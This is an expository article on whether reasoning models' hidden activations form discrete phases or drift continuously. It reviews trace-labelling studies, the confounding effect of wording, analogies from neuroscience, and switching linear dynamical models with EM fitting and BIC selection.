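# Discrete Phases or Continuous Drift in the Hidden Activations of Reasoning Models

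## Reasoning traces, hidden activations and labelled stages

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can fill many pages on a hard mathematics problem. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while it writes. Some have begun to ask whether those numbers fall into stages, as the text seems to.

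Here is an invented trace, far shorter than a real one, for the question "What is 17 × 24?"

1. The problem asks for 17 times 24.
2. I'll split 24 into 20 and 4, then add the two products.
3. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 398.
4. Wait, that sum looks off.
5. 340 + 68 is 408, and going the other way, 240 + 168 is also 408.
6. The answer is 408.

Most readers would easily divide this trace into a set-up, a plan, a computation, a moment of doubt, a check and an answer. They might then picture the model in a planning mode at sentence 2 and a checking mode at sentence 5. Such a mode is a *phase* if it is a distinct kind of internal processing that lasts over a stretch of the trace. The alternative is *drift*, in which the activations change gradually from the first sentence to the last and the stages exist only in the text.

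If phases exist, a developer could monitor a model by identifying its current phase from its hidden activations, and could steer it by altering those activations during the phase that needs changing. If there is only drift, the phases a monitor reports are divided by boundaries its designers chose, and there is no natural moment to intervene.

### From text to trajectory

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the question and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text, and starts the next step. The model uses the same weights at every step, whether the token belongs to a plan or to a check. It has no planning component that switches off when a checking component switches on, so any phases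 must show up in the values that pass through the network.

Those values pass through a stack of *layers*, typically a few dozen. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, a list of several thousand numbers, and this vector is the *hidden activation* of that token at that layer. The layers do not each build a new vector from scratch. Each one reads the running vector and adds something to it, and researchers call the running vector the *residual stream*. The Bau Lab, a group that studies the internals of neural networks, credits the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In the notation of *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on that paper, the first steps are

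$$x_0 = W_E\,t, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h \in H_i} h(x_i), \qquad x_{i+2} = x_{i+1} + m(x_{i+1}).$$

Here $t$ is the token and $W_E$ supplies its starting vector. Each $h$ is an attention head, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token. So the stream starts as a representation of one token and ends as a prediction of the next.

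A trace of ten thousand tokens gives ten thousand vectors at every layer. To make this manageable, researchers usually choose one layer and keep one vector per sentence, such as the vector at the sentence's last token or the average over all its tokens. The invented trace then becomes six points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the path through them in order is the *trajectory*. Researchers disagree about the shape of these trajectories. They might stay within a few regions or follow a few different rules of motion, with abrupt changes between them, or they might drift gradually.

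Here, a phase is a stage in the sequence of sentences that makes up a trained model's reasoning trace. Two other lines of research also describe stages inside language models, but in different senses. One compares what early and late layers do to a single token, and the other studies training, where abilities can appear abruptly over weeks of learning.

### How different models come by their traces

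An ordinary chat model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o first learns to predict text, then learns from examples and feedback to reply to a user. It works through problems in steps, but briefly. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 olympiad-level problems to a range of models. GPT-4o averaged 690 tokens per response, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 9,250.

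The long traces came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, without first showing it worked examples. The model attempted tasks whose outcomes a program can verify, and the training reinforced whatever led to success. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek described self-verification and reflection in R1-Zero's outputs, along with poor readability and language mixing. For R1 itself, the company added supervised examples and a filtering step to fix the prose while keeping the reasoning behaviour. R1's traces may therefore look orderly partly because DeepSeek trained the model to write readably.

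A *distilled* model learns to produce reasoning traces by training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller existing models from the Qwen and Llama families on text generated by R1, never on its activations. The training set for the Qwen versions had about 800,000 samples, according to the survey. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists versions from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and reports that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone for small models. These models are public and fairly small, which makes it convenient to record their activations.

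It also makes them a slightly awkward test case. The 1.5-billion-parameter student divides its output much as its teacher, R1, does. Li and colleagues found that 34% of the student's tokens go to carrying out a plan and 27% to analysing the problem, compared with 36% and 31% for R1. Imitating text was enough to transfer that profile, but it may not have transferred the teacher's internal organisation, so a finding about activations in one kind of model may not apply to another.

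### Stages in the written trace

The expectation of phases comes mostly from reading traces, but people were dividing problem-solving into stages before language models existed. The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld studied hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems, and in 1985 he described their work as a sequence of *episodes*: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. A seventh, Monitor, came later and covers remarks about how the work is going, such as "But wait, hold on."

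Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied these seven types to R1. Annotators hand-labelled 3,087 sentences from its traces on 38 questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The most likely transitions between different types were Read to Analyze, Plan to Implement, and Explore to Analyze.

The annotators also had difficulty labelling sentences that fit two categories. R1 would spend several paragraphs verifying a result, and within that stretch it would plan how to verify and then compute, so a planning sentence could count as either planning or checking. In the SAT study, Li and colleagues recorded both, giving each paragraph a coarse label (General, Explore or Verify) and each sentence a fine one. Because a phase lasts for some time, it looks more like the paragraph label. The larger follow-up study kept only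 the sentence labels, because they are easier to apply at scale.

That follow-up is the work on 100 olympiad-level problems. Li and colleagues named their labelling system ThinkARM and added an eighth type, Answer, for the point where the model commits to a solution. They first tested GPT-5 on 7,067 sentences that people had already labelled, and its labels matched theirs 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They then had GPT-5 label 410,991 sentences from 15 models.

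That is good agreement, but the errors cluster. Of the sentences that people had marked Analyze, GPT-5 marked 16% as Implement. Even a capable reader of the text apparently finds it hard to distinguish thinking about a problem from working on it.

Li and colleagues divided each trace into 25 equal parts and measured where the tokens of each type fall. Read, Analyze, Plan and Explore are concentrated towards the start, and Implement peaks in the middle. Verify becomes steadily more common, Monitor is common at both ends, and Answer rises sharply at the end. They call this three-part pattern a "heartbeat", and it is probably the most direct source of the idea that a reasoning model sets up, executes and then converges.

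But the curves are averages over many traces, so a smooth rise in Verify could come from traces that each switch sharply to checking at different points, or from traces that each gradually do more checking. The heartbeat therefore does not establish that there are lasting blocks, even in the text.

The order of labels within single traces looks less like a steady progression through stages. A short loop from Explore to Monitor and back is the feature that most distinguishes a reasoning trace from the final write-up that follows it. Ordinary chat responses mostly lack these loops and move forward into implementation. Qwen-3-32B can do both. With reasoning switched off, it put 66% of its tokens into Implement and 1% into Explore, and with reasoning switched on, 37% and 12%. The mix also depends on the problem. In reasoning mode, Qwen-3-32B used 56% of its tokens on Verify for grade-school word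 problems, compared with 11% for the olympiad set.

Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, took the idea of stages most literally. They describe a trace as a finite-state machine, a device that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and jumps between them. Theirs has six:

- initialization, where the model restates or frames the task
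- deduction, which covers inference and calculation
- augmentation, a broad class that takes in recalling a fact, testing an example, planning and double-checking
- uncertainty estimation
- backtracking
- final conclusion

They collected traces from three open models on 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 50 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o-mini did the labelling. The probability of moving from state $s_i$ to state $s_j$ is then a matter of counting moves over all the traces in a dataset:

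$$P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{C(s_i \to s_j)}{\sum_k C(s_i \to s_k)}.$$

The traces again loop between stages. On the science questions, 65% of Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning's moves out of deduction went to uncertainty. From uncertainty, it returned to deduction 48% of the time, moved to augmentation 44% of the time, and backtracked only 7% of the time. On the competition problems, longer traces were associated with higher accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low effort averaged about 30 labelled sentences and solved 43%, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 226 and solved 83%. On the science questions, the longest traces were not the most accurate.

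Two raters reviewed a tenth of the labels, and Shahariar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89. Reviewing an existing label is probably easier than assigning one blind, so this figure is not really comparable with ThinkARM's 0.83.

Some of the tidiness also comes from the method. The labelling instructions allowed initialization and conclusion to appear at most once each, so most traces have a clean start and finish by rule. A more serious problem for the question of phases is that the analysis merges consecutive identical labels, so twenty sentences of deduction in a row count the same as one. Merging makes the transitions easier to read but discards how long each state lasts, which is the main difference between a phase and a passing label. Shahariar and colleagues list as a limitation that their states are discrete while reasoning in these models is "inherently continuous and context-dependent".

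Pooled counts, such as a transition matrix summed over traces, can also describe a few very long traces more than the typical one. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a paper on a measurement system for AI agents, reports that verification made up 26.7% of all steps in one agent's failed runs on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The share fell to 3.4% when each run was counted equally, because a single run had contributed 211 of the 217 verification steps.

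In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used Schoenfeld's seven types to compare recent frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra. They found a broadly similar mix of types in all the models, with analysis and implementation taking the largest shares.

So people and labelling models can sort the sentences of a trace into functional types and mostly agree, but the number of types varies between studies. The schemes described so far have six, seven and eight. *TRACES* (2026) asked a language model for open-ended labels, merged the similar ones by hand and got 13 or 14. A taxonomy by Kargupta and colleagues, which the ThinkARM study discusses, has 28 elements. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) uses a different set made for programming tasks, and human annotators agreed with its machine-made labels at a kappa of 0.82.

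High agreement within each labelling scheme doesn't help in choosing between schemes. Annotators can agree because they share the same definitions, even though nothing in the reasoning may change where one label ends and the next begins. *AlphaDiana* cautions that its labels "are categories, not a prescribed stage sequence".

### Why the wording gets in the way

None of these schemes uses the activations, and Shahariar and colleagues state that their scheme describes the text and that they make no claim about internal mechanisms. The obvious next step is to record the activation trajectory, colour each point by the stage label of its sentence, and see whether the colours separate.

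They would separate in almost any language model, with or without phases. The residual stream at each token starts as a representation of that token, so sentences made of different words begin from different vectors. In the invented trace, sentence 3 is mostly digits and sentence 4 starts with "Wait", and this difference in wording is enough to separate their average vectors.

Stage labels are closely tied to word choice. The ThinkARM study found that each of its types has its own vocabulary: "suspect" and "maybe" for Explore, "calculate" and "formalize" for Plan, "confusing" and "messy" for Monitor. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the types reflect real differences in behaviour, which is a reasonable interpretation of the text. But it confounds comparisons of activations, because a difference between Explore and Plan vectors may only reflect the difference between words like "maybe"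 and "calculate".

In the finite-state work, the labels depend partly on wording by design, because GPT-4o-mini labelled the paragraphs under instructions to find changes of state through cues such as "however", "maybe" and "wait". In the SAT study, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on part of their labelled sentences. It then recovered 73% of the human labels on the rest from the wording alone.

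In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured the confound. They had GPT-5 label spans in mathematical traces with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and then trained classifiers to predict the operation from different inputs. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a span of the right type above a span of another type, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

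| Input to the classifier | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace only | 0.718 | 0.751 |
| Word counts only | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Hidden activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

Position alone predicts the stage much better than guessing, as expected if set-ups come first and answers last. Using word counts brings the score most of the way to the one from activations. An experimenter who reported only the bottom row would have a striking result but wouldn't know how much of it was due to vocabulary.

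The activations do score higher, and the gap held in some stricter tests. For each span, Jeong and colleagues compared two others, one with similar words but a different label and one with different words but the same label. The median result favoured the label over the wording for all eight operations, although the confidence interval excluded zero for only five. With spans full of vocabulary typical of another operation, the activation classifier still reached 0.919 on Qwen3-8B. So activations contain information about the operation that word counts don't capture.

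The activations' advantage over a word count need not come from phases. A word count ignores word order and everything earlier in the trace, while a language model's activations summarise both. Activations that simply represented the text well would therefore beat a word count too. The labels are also limited to information that a good enough reader could find in the text, because GPT-5 assigned them by reading it.

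The labels are also noisy. GPT-5 matched the majority human label on 76% of the 84 spans that people checked. Jeong and colleagues warn against treating the labels as "ground-truth labels of latent cognitive states".

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) provides some evidence that the structure a person finds in a trace can differ from the features that make the trace useful to a model. It compared several kinds of trace as training material. Models fine-tuned on R1's traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the hardest to predict and understand. Algorithmically generated traces were the easiest for people and the least useful for training. The experiment did not examine activations, so it does not show whether phases exist. However, its results make it risky to assume that a division that helps a reader follow the trace also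 matches a division in the model's computation. A case for phases therefore needs some feature of the trajectory that the wording of the trace does not already explain.

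## What would count as a phase

The claim that a reasoning model has phases is too vague to test. It could mean only that planning sentences and checking sentences have different activations on average. It could also mean the stronger claim that the model switches between a few modes, and that forcing it into a checking mode would make it start checking. It is easy to produce evidence for the weaker claim and treat it as support for the stronger one.

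### Seven claims and their tests

Here are seven claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a result that would refute it.

1. Activations differ on average between labelled stages. This is false if a classifier trained on activations cannot tell Plan sentences from Verify sentences in new traces better than chance.
2. Activations form separate clusters with sparse ground between them. A crowded middle would refute this: many sentences whose vectors lie about halfway between the supposed planning and checking clusters.
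3. The modes last for many steps and change abruptly. This fails if the typical mode ends after a sentence or two, or if the activations move no further across a boundary than they do between neighbouring sentences inside a mode.
4. An unsupervised method, which never sees the stage labels, recovers the same modes every time. The analyst reruns it with a new random seed, then tries a different algorithm and a different set of problems. If the boundaries move, the claim fails.
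5. The modes are not just position in the trace, token type or wording. If those three things predict a sentence's mode almost perfectly, the activations have added nothing.
6. The modes predict held-out activations better than an equally flexible smooth model. The analyst fits both models to some traces and scores them on others, and a tie is enough to sink the claim.
7. Changing the mode changes the reasoning as predicted. An experimenter moves the activations from the planning mode to the checking mode, and the model should begin to check. If it carries on planning, or just writes worse text, the modes are probably not part of how it reasons.

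The order of these claims is only rough, because a later claim can hold where an earlier one fails. Two modes could occupy the same region of activation space but differ in how the activations move through it, giving phases without clusters. An intervention can also succeed without any modes. If a continuous variable controls how much checking the model does, increasing that variable will produce more checking. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter would have to vary the size of the intervention. With a continuous variable, the response should be roughly proportional to the intervention. With modes, there should be little effect up to some threshold, then a switch that persists after the intervention ends.

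Different average activations across stages are weak evidence for discrete phases, because the averages would also differ under continuous drift. Differences in vocabulary or position alone would separate the averages. If the activations drifted along a line at constant speed, with no modes, early Read sentences and late Answer sentences would still have different averages. With thousands of dimensions and many thousands of sentences, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant.

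Recovery (claim 4) is more demanding, but groups can be highly recoverable even when nothing in the data is discrete. Suppose points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and grouped with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's centre. With four groups, k-means will cut the line near 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It will make nearly the same cuts with a new seed or a fresh sample, so the normalised mutual information between the runs will be close to 1.

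An analysis can also miss modes that are real. Two modes might differ in only a few of several thousand directions, so that ordinary variation between sentences hides the difference. Or each might last for ten tokens while the analyst averages over whole sentences. Failing to find modes is therefore weak evidence against them, unless the analyst has shown that the method would have found modes of that size and duration.

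Brain researchers use stability in much the same way. *The psychological correlates of distinct neural states occurring during wakeful rest* fitted brain scans of resting people with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the data come from a system jumping between a fixed number of unseen states. Ten runs with seven states gave the same decomposition each time, and seven states were also more consistent than nine across two halves of the data. This is a sensible reason to prefer seven states to nine but a weak one to prefer seven states to a continuum, since the evenly spread line would pass a similar test.

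### Stages in human problem solving

For a long time, psychologists who wanted to divide thought into stages had to rely on reaction times. *The Discovery of Processing Stages* explains that a reaction time reflects all the stages together and does not directly measure any one of them.

John Anderson, Aryn Pyke and Jon Fincham tried to measure the stages separately in *Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation* (2016). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in many small volumes of the brain, while people solved mathematics problems. Multivoxel pattern analysis identifies each stage by its pattern of activity across many of those volumes, and a hidden semi-Markov model estimates when the stage begins and ends on each trial. Unlike an ordinary hidden Markov model, in which a state has the same chance of ending at every step,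 a semi-Markov model lets each stage have its own typical duration.

Anderson and colleagues used the method to identify four stages, which they named encoding, planning, solving and responding. These clearly resemble Schoenfeld's Read, Plan and Implement and the later Answer, although the evidence here comes from brain activity and not from what the participants said.

Anderson and colleagues tested their stage labels by checking whether factors that should affect a given stage did affect it. A planning stage, for instance, should last longer on problems that are harder to plan, but not on problems that only need more arithmetic. An analyst could apply the same test to a reasoning model by choosing problems that differ only in how much planning they need and seeing which regime gets longer. This test is less direct than altering the activations, but much harder to pass by chance than a comparison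 of averages.

To check the method against a known answer, Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019), in *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*, applied it to an experiment whose task boundaries should separate the states. It located those boundaries accurately. They then tested it on synthetic data, varying the noise, the number and duration of states, and the number of experimental conditions, all of which affect the method's performance.

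These checks are good evidence that the method can find states that exist. They are weaker evidence that it avoids false alarms. A model set to divide each trial into four stages will return four stages whether or not they exist, and tests on data that already contain states can't expose this error. Testing for it requires comparing the discrete model with one in which change is smooth.

### Steps or ramps in parietal neurons

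Neuroscientists have argued about such a competition for about a decade. In the experiments, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots, judges their overall direction, and reports it by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, gradually raise or lower their firing rates while the monkey decides. Most researchers took this ramp to reflect evidence accumulating towards a decision.

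But the ramp appears in averages over many trials. If a neuron's firing rate jumps at a different moment on each trial, the average will also ramp. The "heartbeat" curves of stage labels are ambiguous in the same way. Averages can also hide differences between two systems. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that LIP and the superior colliculus, which receives signals from LIP, had similar average activity during the dots task but different dynamics on single trials.

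Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, therefore fitted models to single trials. In their ramping model, the quantity $x$ behind the firing rate follows a random walk with a steady drift,

$$\Delta x = \mu\,\Delta t + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 \Delta t),$$

where $\mu$ depends on the strength and direction of the motion and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The walk stops if it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an intermediate value and jumps at most once, up or down, at a random time. The strength of the motion affects when the jump comes and which way it goes.

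They fitted both models to 40 neurons whose activity ramped on average and depended strongly on the monkey's choice. They compared the fits using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which favours models that make the data probable and penalises complexity. The stepping model scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. The difference was large enough to count by convention as strong support for stepping in 25 neurons and for the other model in 6.

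The stepping model also better predicted the variance of a neuron's firing, which neither model had been fitted to. This variance fell over time on trials with strong motion away from the neuron's preferred target. The stepping model roughly reproduced the pattern of variance across conditions ($R^2$ = 0.40), while the ramping model did worse than a flat line ($R^2$ = −0.49). The inferred steps also carried more information about the monkey's choice than raw spike counts did, even though the model was fitted without the choices.

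The paper's most striking plot aligns the trials at their inferred steps before averaging, and shows a clean jump instead of a ramp. Latimer and colleagues rightly cautioned that such plots do not rule out ramping. An algorithm that fits a step places it where the rate seems to change most, so averaging around those points makes even smooth but noisy data appear to jump. The same caution applies to plots of a language model's activations aligned at inferred regime boundaries.

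The replies were mostly about whether the comparison was fair to the ramping model. In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the stepping model let a step come at any time, whereas the ramping model made the ramp begin at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey needed 70 to 310 milliseconds to accumulate its evidence, in trials lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. A short ramp that started at an unpredictable time would therefore fit the stepping model better.

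They also pointed to a different kind of experiment, in which the evidence arrives as a sequence of shapes. If each neuron steps only once, later shapes should have less effect on average, because the neuron is more likely to have stepped already. But the effect did not shrink. In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer and colleagues replied that the comment dealt with extrapolations they had never asserted, and that results from other tasks had no bearing on their findings from their own task.

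Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a more specific fault in the ramping model, which had an upper bound but no lower one. When the evidence went against a neuron's preferred target, the model's firing rate had to keep falling towards zero. Real neurons level off, at about 10 spikes per second on average in these data. Every late spike therefore counted heavily against the ramping model, while the stepping model could fit these spikes with a lower rate of 10.

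They showed the effect with simulations. The comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one of the data sets generated from the original ramping model, but it strongly favoured stepping when they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same ramping process. The real neurons fitted this diagnosis too. Ramping won for 5 of the 9 neurons whose lower rate was under 2 spikes per second, but for only 4 of the other 31.

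This result is worrying for anyone who relies on model comparison. Latimer and colleagues penalised complexity and validated their procedure on simulated data, but it still misclassified ramps as steps. The validation succeeded because the simulated neurons lacked the feature of real neurons that caused this error.

In *No cause for pause* (2017), Latimer, Huk and Pillow repeated the comparison with a ramping model that could level off above zero. Each model was now the better fit for roughly half of the neurons. They still held to their original point, because the stepping model did better when they fitted only the early part of each trial, and many of the neurons whose better-fitting model changed had never shown a classic ramp.

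Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, also got a near-even split after they gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and let its output flatten at high values. For many neurons, however, the best-fitting ramp was extremely noisy. With enough noise, a random walk can cover most of its range in a few moments, which looks a lot like a step. They concluded that stepping and ramping may be less distinct than they sound.

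More recently, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and combined them into a single signal for each trial. They tested this signal for two signatures of a random walk, rather than comparing how well two models fitted. The signal's variance across trials should grow with time, and the correlation between its values at two moments should depend in a specific way on how far apart the moments are and how late they come. Both patterns appeared across 5,927 trials with weak or no net motion, though the correlation analysis needed one free parameter to allow for other sources of variance.

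That strongly supports gradual change in the population as a whole. It is less direct evidence about single neurons because, as Latimer and colleagues noted in 2015, the population's average activity could also ramp if each neuron stepped at a different time. Similarly, in a language model, the whole residual-stream vector might drift while its components along a few directions switch abruptly.

The dispute also gives "equally flexible" in claim 6 a more exact meaning. The smooth model must be able to produce the ordinary features of the data, such as a plateau, a variable starting time or uneven noise, and matching the number of parameters does not guarantee this. Suppose a reasoning model's activations move quickly at the start of a trace and then level off. A smooth model limited to constant speed will fit worse than a switching model, whose regimes can differ in speed, but this is not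 evidence of phases. Before believing such a result, an analyst should generate smooth data with the same plateau and noise as the real trajectories, and check how often the switching model still fits better.

### Discrete causes, graded activations

So far the question has been whether discrete-looking results could come from a smooth process. A discrete process can also leave graded activations behind.

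Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on text from very simple machines. One machine that they use as an illustration writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, over and over. It has three hidden states, one for each kind of digit it might write next. An observer who knows these rules but not the machine's current state must work with probabilities, and revises them after every digit:

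| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, then 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a *belief state*. If $\eta$ is the current row and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for moving between hidden states while writing digit $x$, the next row is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

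where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator just makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

In this machine the observer soon becomes certain of the hidden state, and from then on the belief moves only between the three corners of the triangle. For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a machine called Mess3, which also has three hidden states but whose output never fully reveals the current one. Although Mess3 is always in one of those three states, the best possible belief about which one can take infinitely many values, which form a fractal inside the triangle.

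They trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3's output and never showed it the hidden states. Then they fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting a flexible map to high-dimensional data.

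The activations in that residual stream are not discrete, so an analyst who looked for three clusters there might well conclude, wrongly, that the machine isn't either. Similarly, a reasoning model's training text could come from writers who plan first and check later, while the model's activations represent only a graded estimate of which they are doing. The absence of clusters would be evidence against distinct modes in the model's own processing, but it would not show that the text has no real stages.

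Examining a single layer, as is usual, can also hide discrete structure. Shai and colleagues studied a second machine, which writes two random binary digits and then a third that depends on them. It has just 36 belief states. No linear map from a single layer recovered this discrete set well, and it appeared only when they joined the activations of all the layers.

These systems had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect that the full set of beliefs would not fit in the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it in some unknown way. They also did not test whether the network computes its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. We cannot predict from this result what the activations of a reasoning model look like.

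The test for abrupt change is harder to interpret if a reasoning model's activations include an estimate of whether a check has begun. How far that estimate shifts would depend on the latest evidence. Several ambiguous sentences might shift it slowly, while the single word "Wait" might shift it almost all the way at once. The same updating process would then produce drift in some traces and jumps in others.

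## How switching models look for phases, and how they can report them in smooth drift

Researchers usually look for phases in a trajectory with a *switching model*, short for switching linear dynamical system. It treats the trajectory as a series of hidden regimes, each with its own simple rule for how the activations move. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted one to ordinary chat models, and Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted one to models trained to reason. Both papers report several regimes. But a switching model can also fit several regimes to activations that drift smoothly, and score well. Two small examples show how.

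### The model

Let $z_t$ be the activation at sentence $t$, after the analyst has reduced it from several thousand numbers to a few dozen or fewer. The model has a fixed number of regimes, $K$, and exactly one of them, $s_t$, is active at each sentence. The regimes follow a Markov chain, which means that the next regime depends only on the current one:

$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}.$$

The transition matrix $T$ is like the one Shahariar and colleagues computed from stage labels, except that nobody can observe the regimes directly. The active regime then determines how the activation moves:

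$$z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_s), \qquad s = s_{t+1}.$$

Here $A_s$ is a matrix, $b_s$ is a vector, and $\Sigma_s$ sets the size of the noise. If $z$ were a single number, a regime with $A = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ would move it a fifth of the way towards 1 at each sentence. A regime with $A = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ would raise it by 0.1 each time. In a *constant* regime, $A = 0$, so the current activation has no influence and the next one lands near $b$.

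A switching model has no intermediate regimes. A fit may give two regimes a probability of one half each at some sentence, but this means that either one could be active, not that the two are blended.

### How analysts fit it

The analyst has the activations but doesn't know the regimes or their rules. The fitting procedure, *expectation-maximisation*, starts from a rough guess, then alternates between using the current rules to estimate the likely regimes and using those regimes to re-estimate the rules by regression.

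1. **Forward pass.** Going from the first sentence to the last, the analyst computes the probability of each regime given the activations so far. Suppose there are two regimes, red and blue, that each persist with probability 0.9, and that red currently has probability 0.8. Before the next activation arrives, red's probability there is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If that activation is three times as likely under the blue rule, the probability of blue rises from 0.26 to 0.51.
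2. **Backward pass.** Going from the last sentence to the first, the analyst computes how well each regime accounts for everything that comes later. If the later activations are nine times as likely when our sentence is blue, the probability of blue rises again, to 0.90.
3. **Weighted regression.** Each regime gets the $A$ and $b$ that best predict each activation from the one before it, with every sentence weighted by its probability of belonging to that regime. Our sentence counts 0.9 towards blue and 0.1 towards red. The same weights give the noise, and fractional counts of the moves between regimes give $T$.
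4. **Repeat.** The new rules change the probabilities, so the analyst returns to the forward pass. Harrasse and colleagues run 50 rounds. No round makes the fit worse, but the procedure can settle on a mediocre solution, which is why several starting points are advisable.

The two passes are exact because the analyst treats the reduced activation $z$ as known. In the general form of the model, $z$ is also hidden, and the analyst has only noisy measurements of it. *Expectation Propogation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks* (2013) notes that exact inference is then NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The analyst would have to track every possible history of regimes, and four regimes over thirty sentences have about $10^{18}$ histories.

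The procedure needs $K$ in advance. An extra regime never makes the best achievable fit worse, so choosing the best fit would always favour more regimes. Analysts usually try several values and keep the one with the lowest *Bayesian information criterion*,

$$\mathrm{BIC}(K) = -2\log L + p\log N.$$

$L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, $p$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is the number of observations. When $z$ has $d$ dimensions, Harrasse and colleagues count

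$$p = K(K-1) + K\left(d^2 + d + \tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}\right),$$

where the first term is for the transitions and the rest are for each regime's matrix, vector and noise.

Analysts project the activations first to keep this count manageable. With four regimes in 40 dimensions, as in Carson and Reisizadeh's main fit, the formula gives 9,852 parameters. In 2,048 dimensions, which is small for a current model, a single regime would need 6.3 million. Carson and Reisizadeh use principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Their 40 directions capture about half of the variance, so any phase that shows up mainly in the other half will be hard to find.

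BIC is fairly reliable when the data come from regimes. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number* (2023) reports simulations with hidden Markov models. With 500 observations, BIC selected the right number of regimes every time when there were one or two, and 96% of the time when there were three. With 250 observations, it missed the third regime about half the time, so its errors in these simulations came from selecting too few regimes.

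BIC tends instead to select too many states when the data contain structure that the model lacks. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated two-state data with complications such as outliers or variation over time, and found that the extra states accounted for the neglected structure. BIC assumes that at least one candidate is a good approximation of the process that produced the data. If every candidate is a switching model, the lowest BIC only identifies the best switching model.

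### The scores

*Persistence* is the probability that a sentence has the same regime as the one before it. Analysts read it off the diagonal of $T$ or estimate it by counting how often neighbouring sentences share a regime. A persistence of 0.9 means that a regime lasts ten sentences on average. Harrasse and colleagues prove that persistence becomes ambiguous when $K$ is too large. The model can split one regime into identical copies and switch between them, which lowers persistence without changing the fit.

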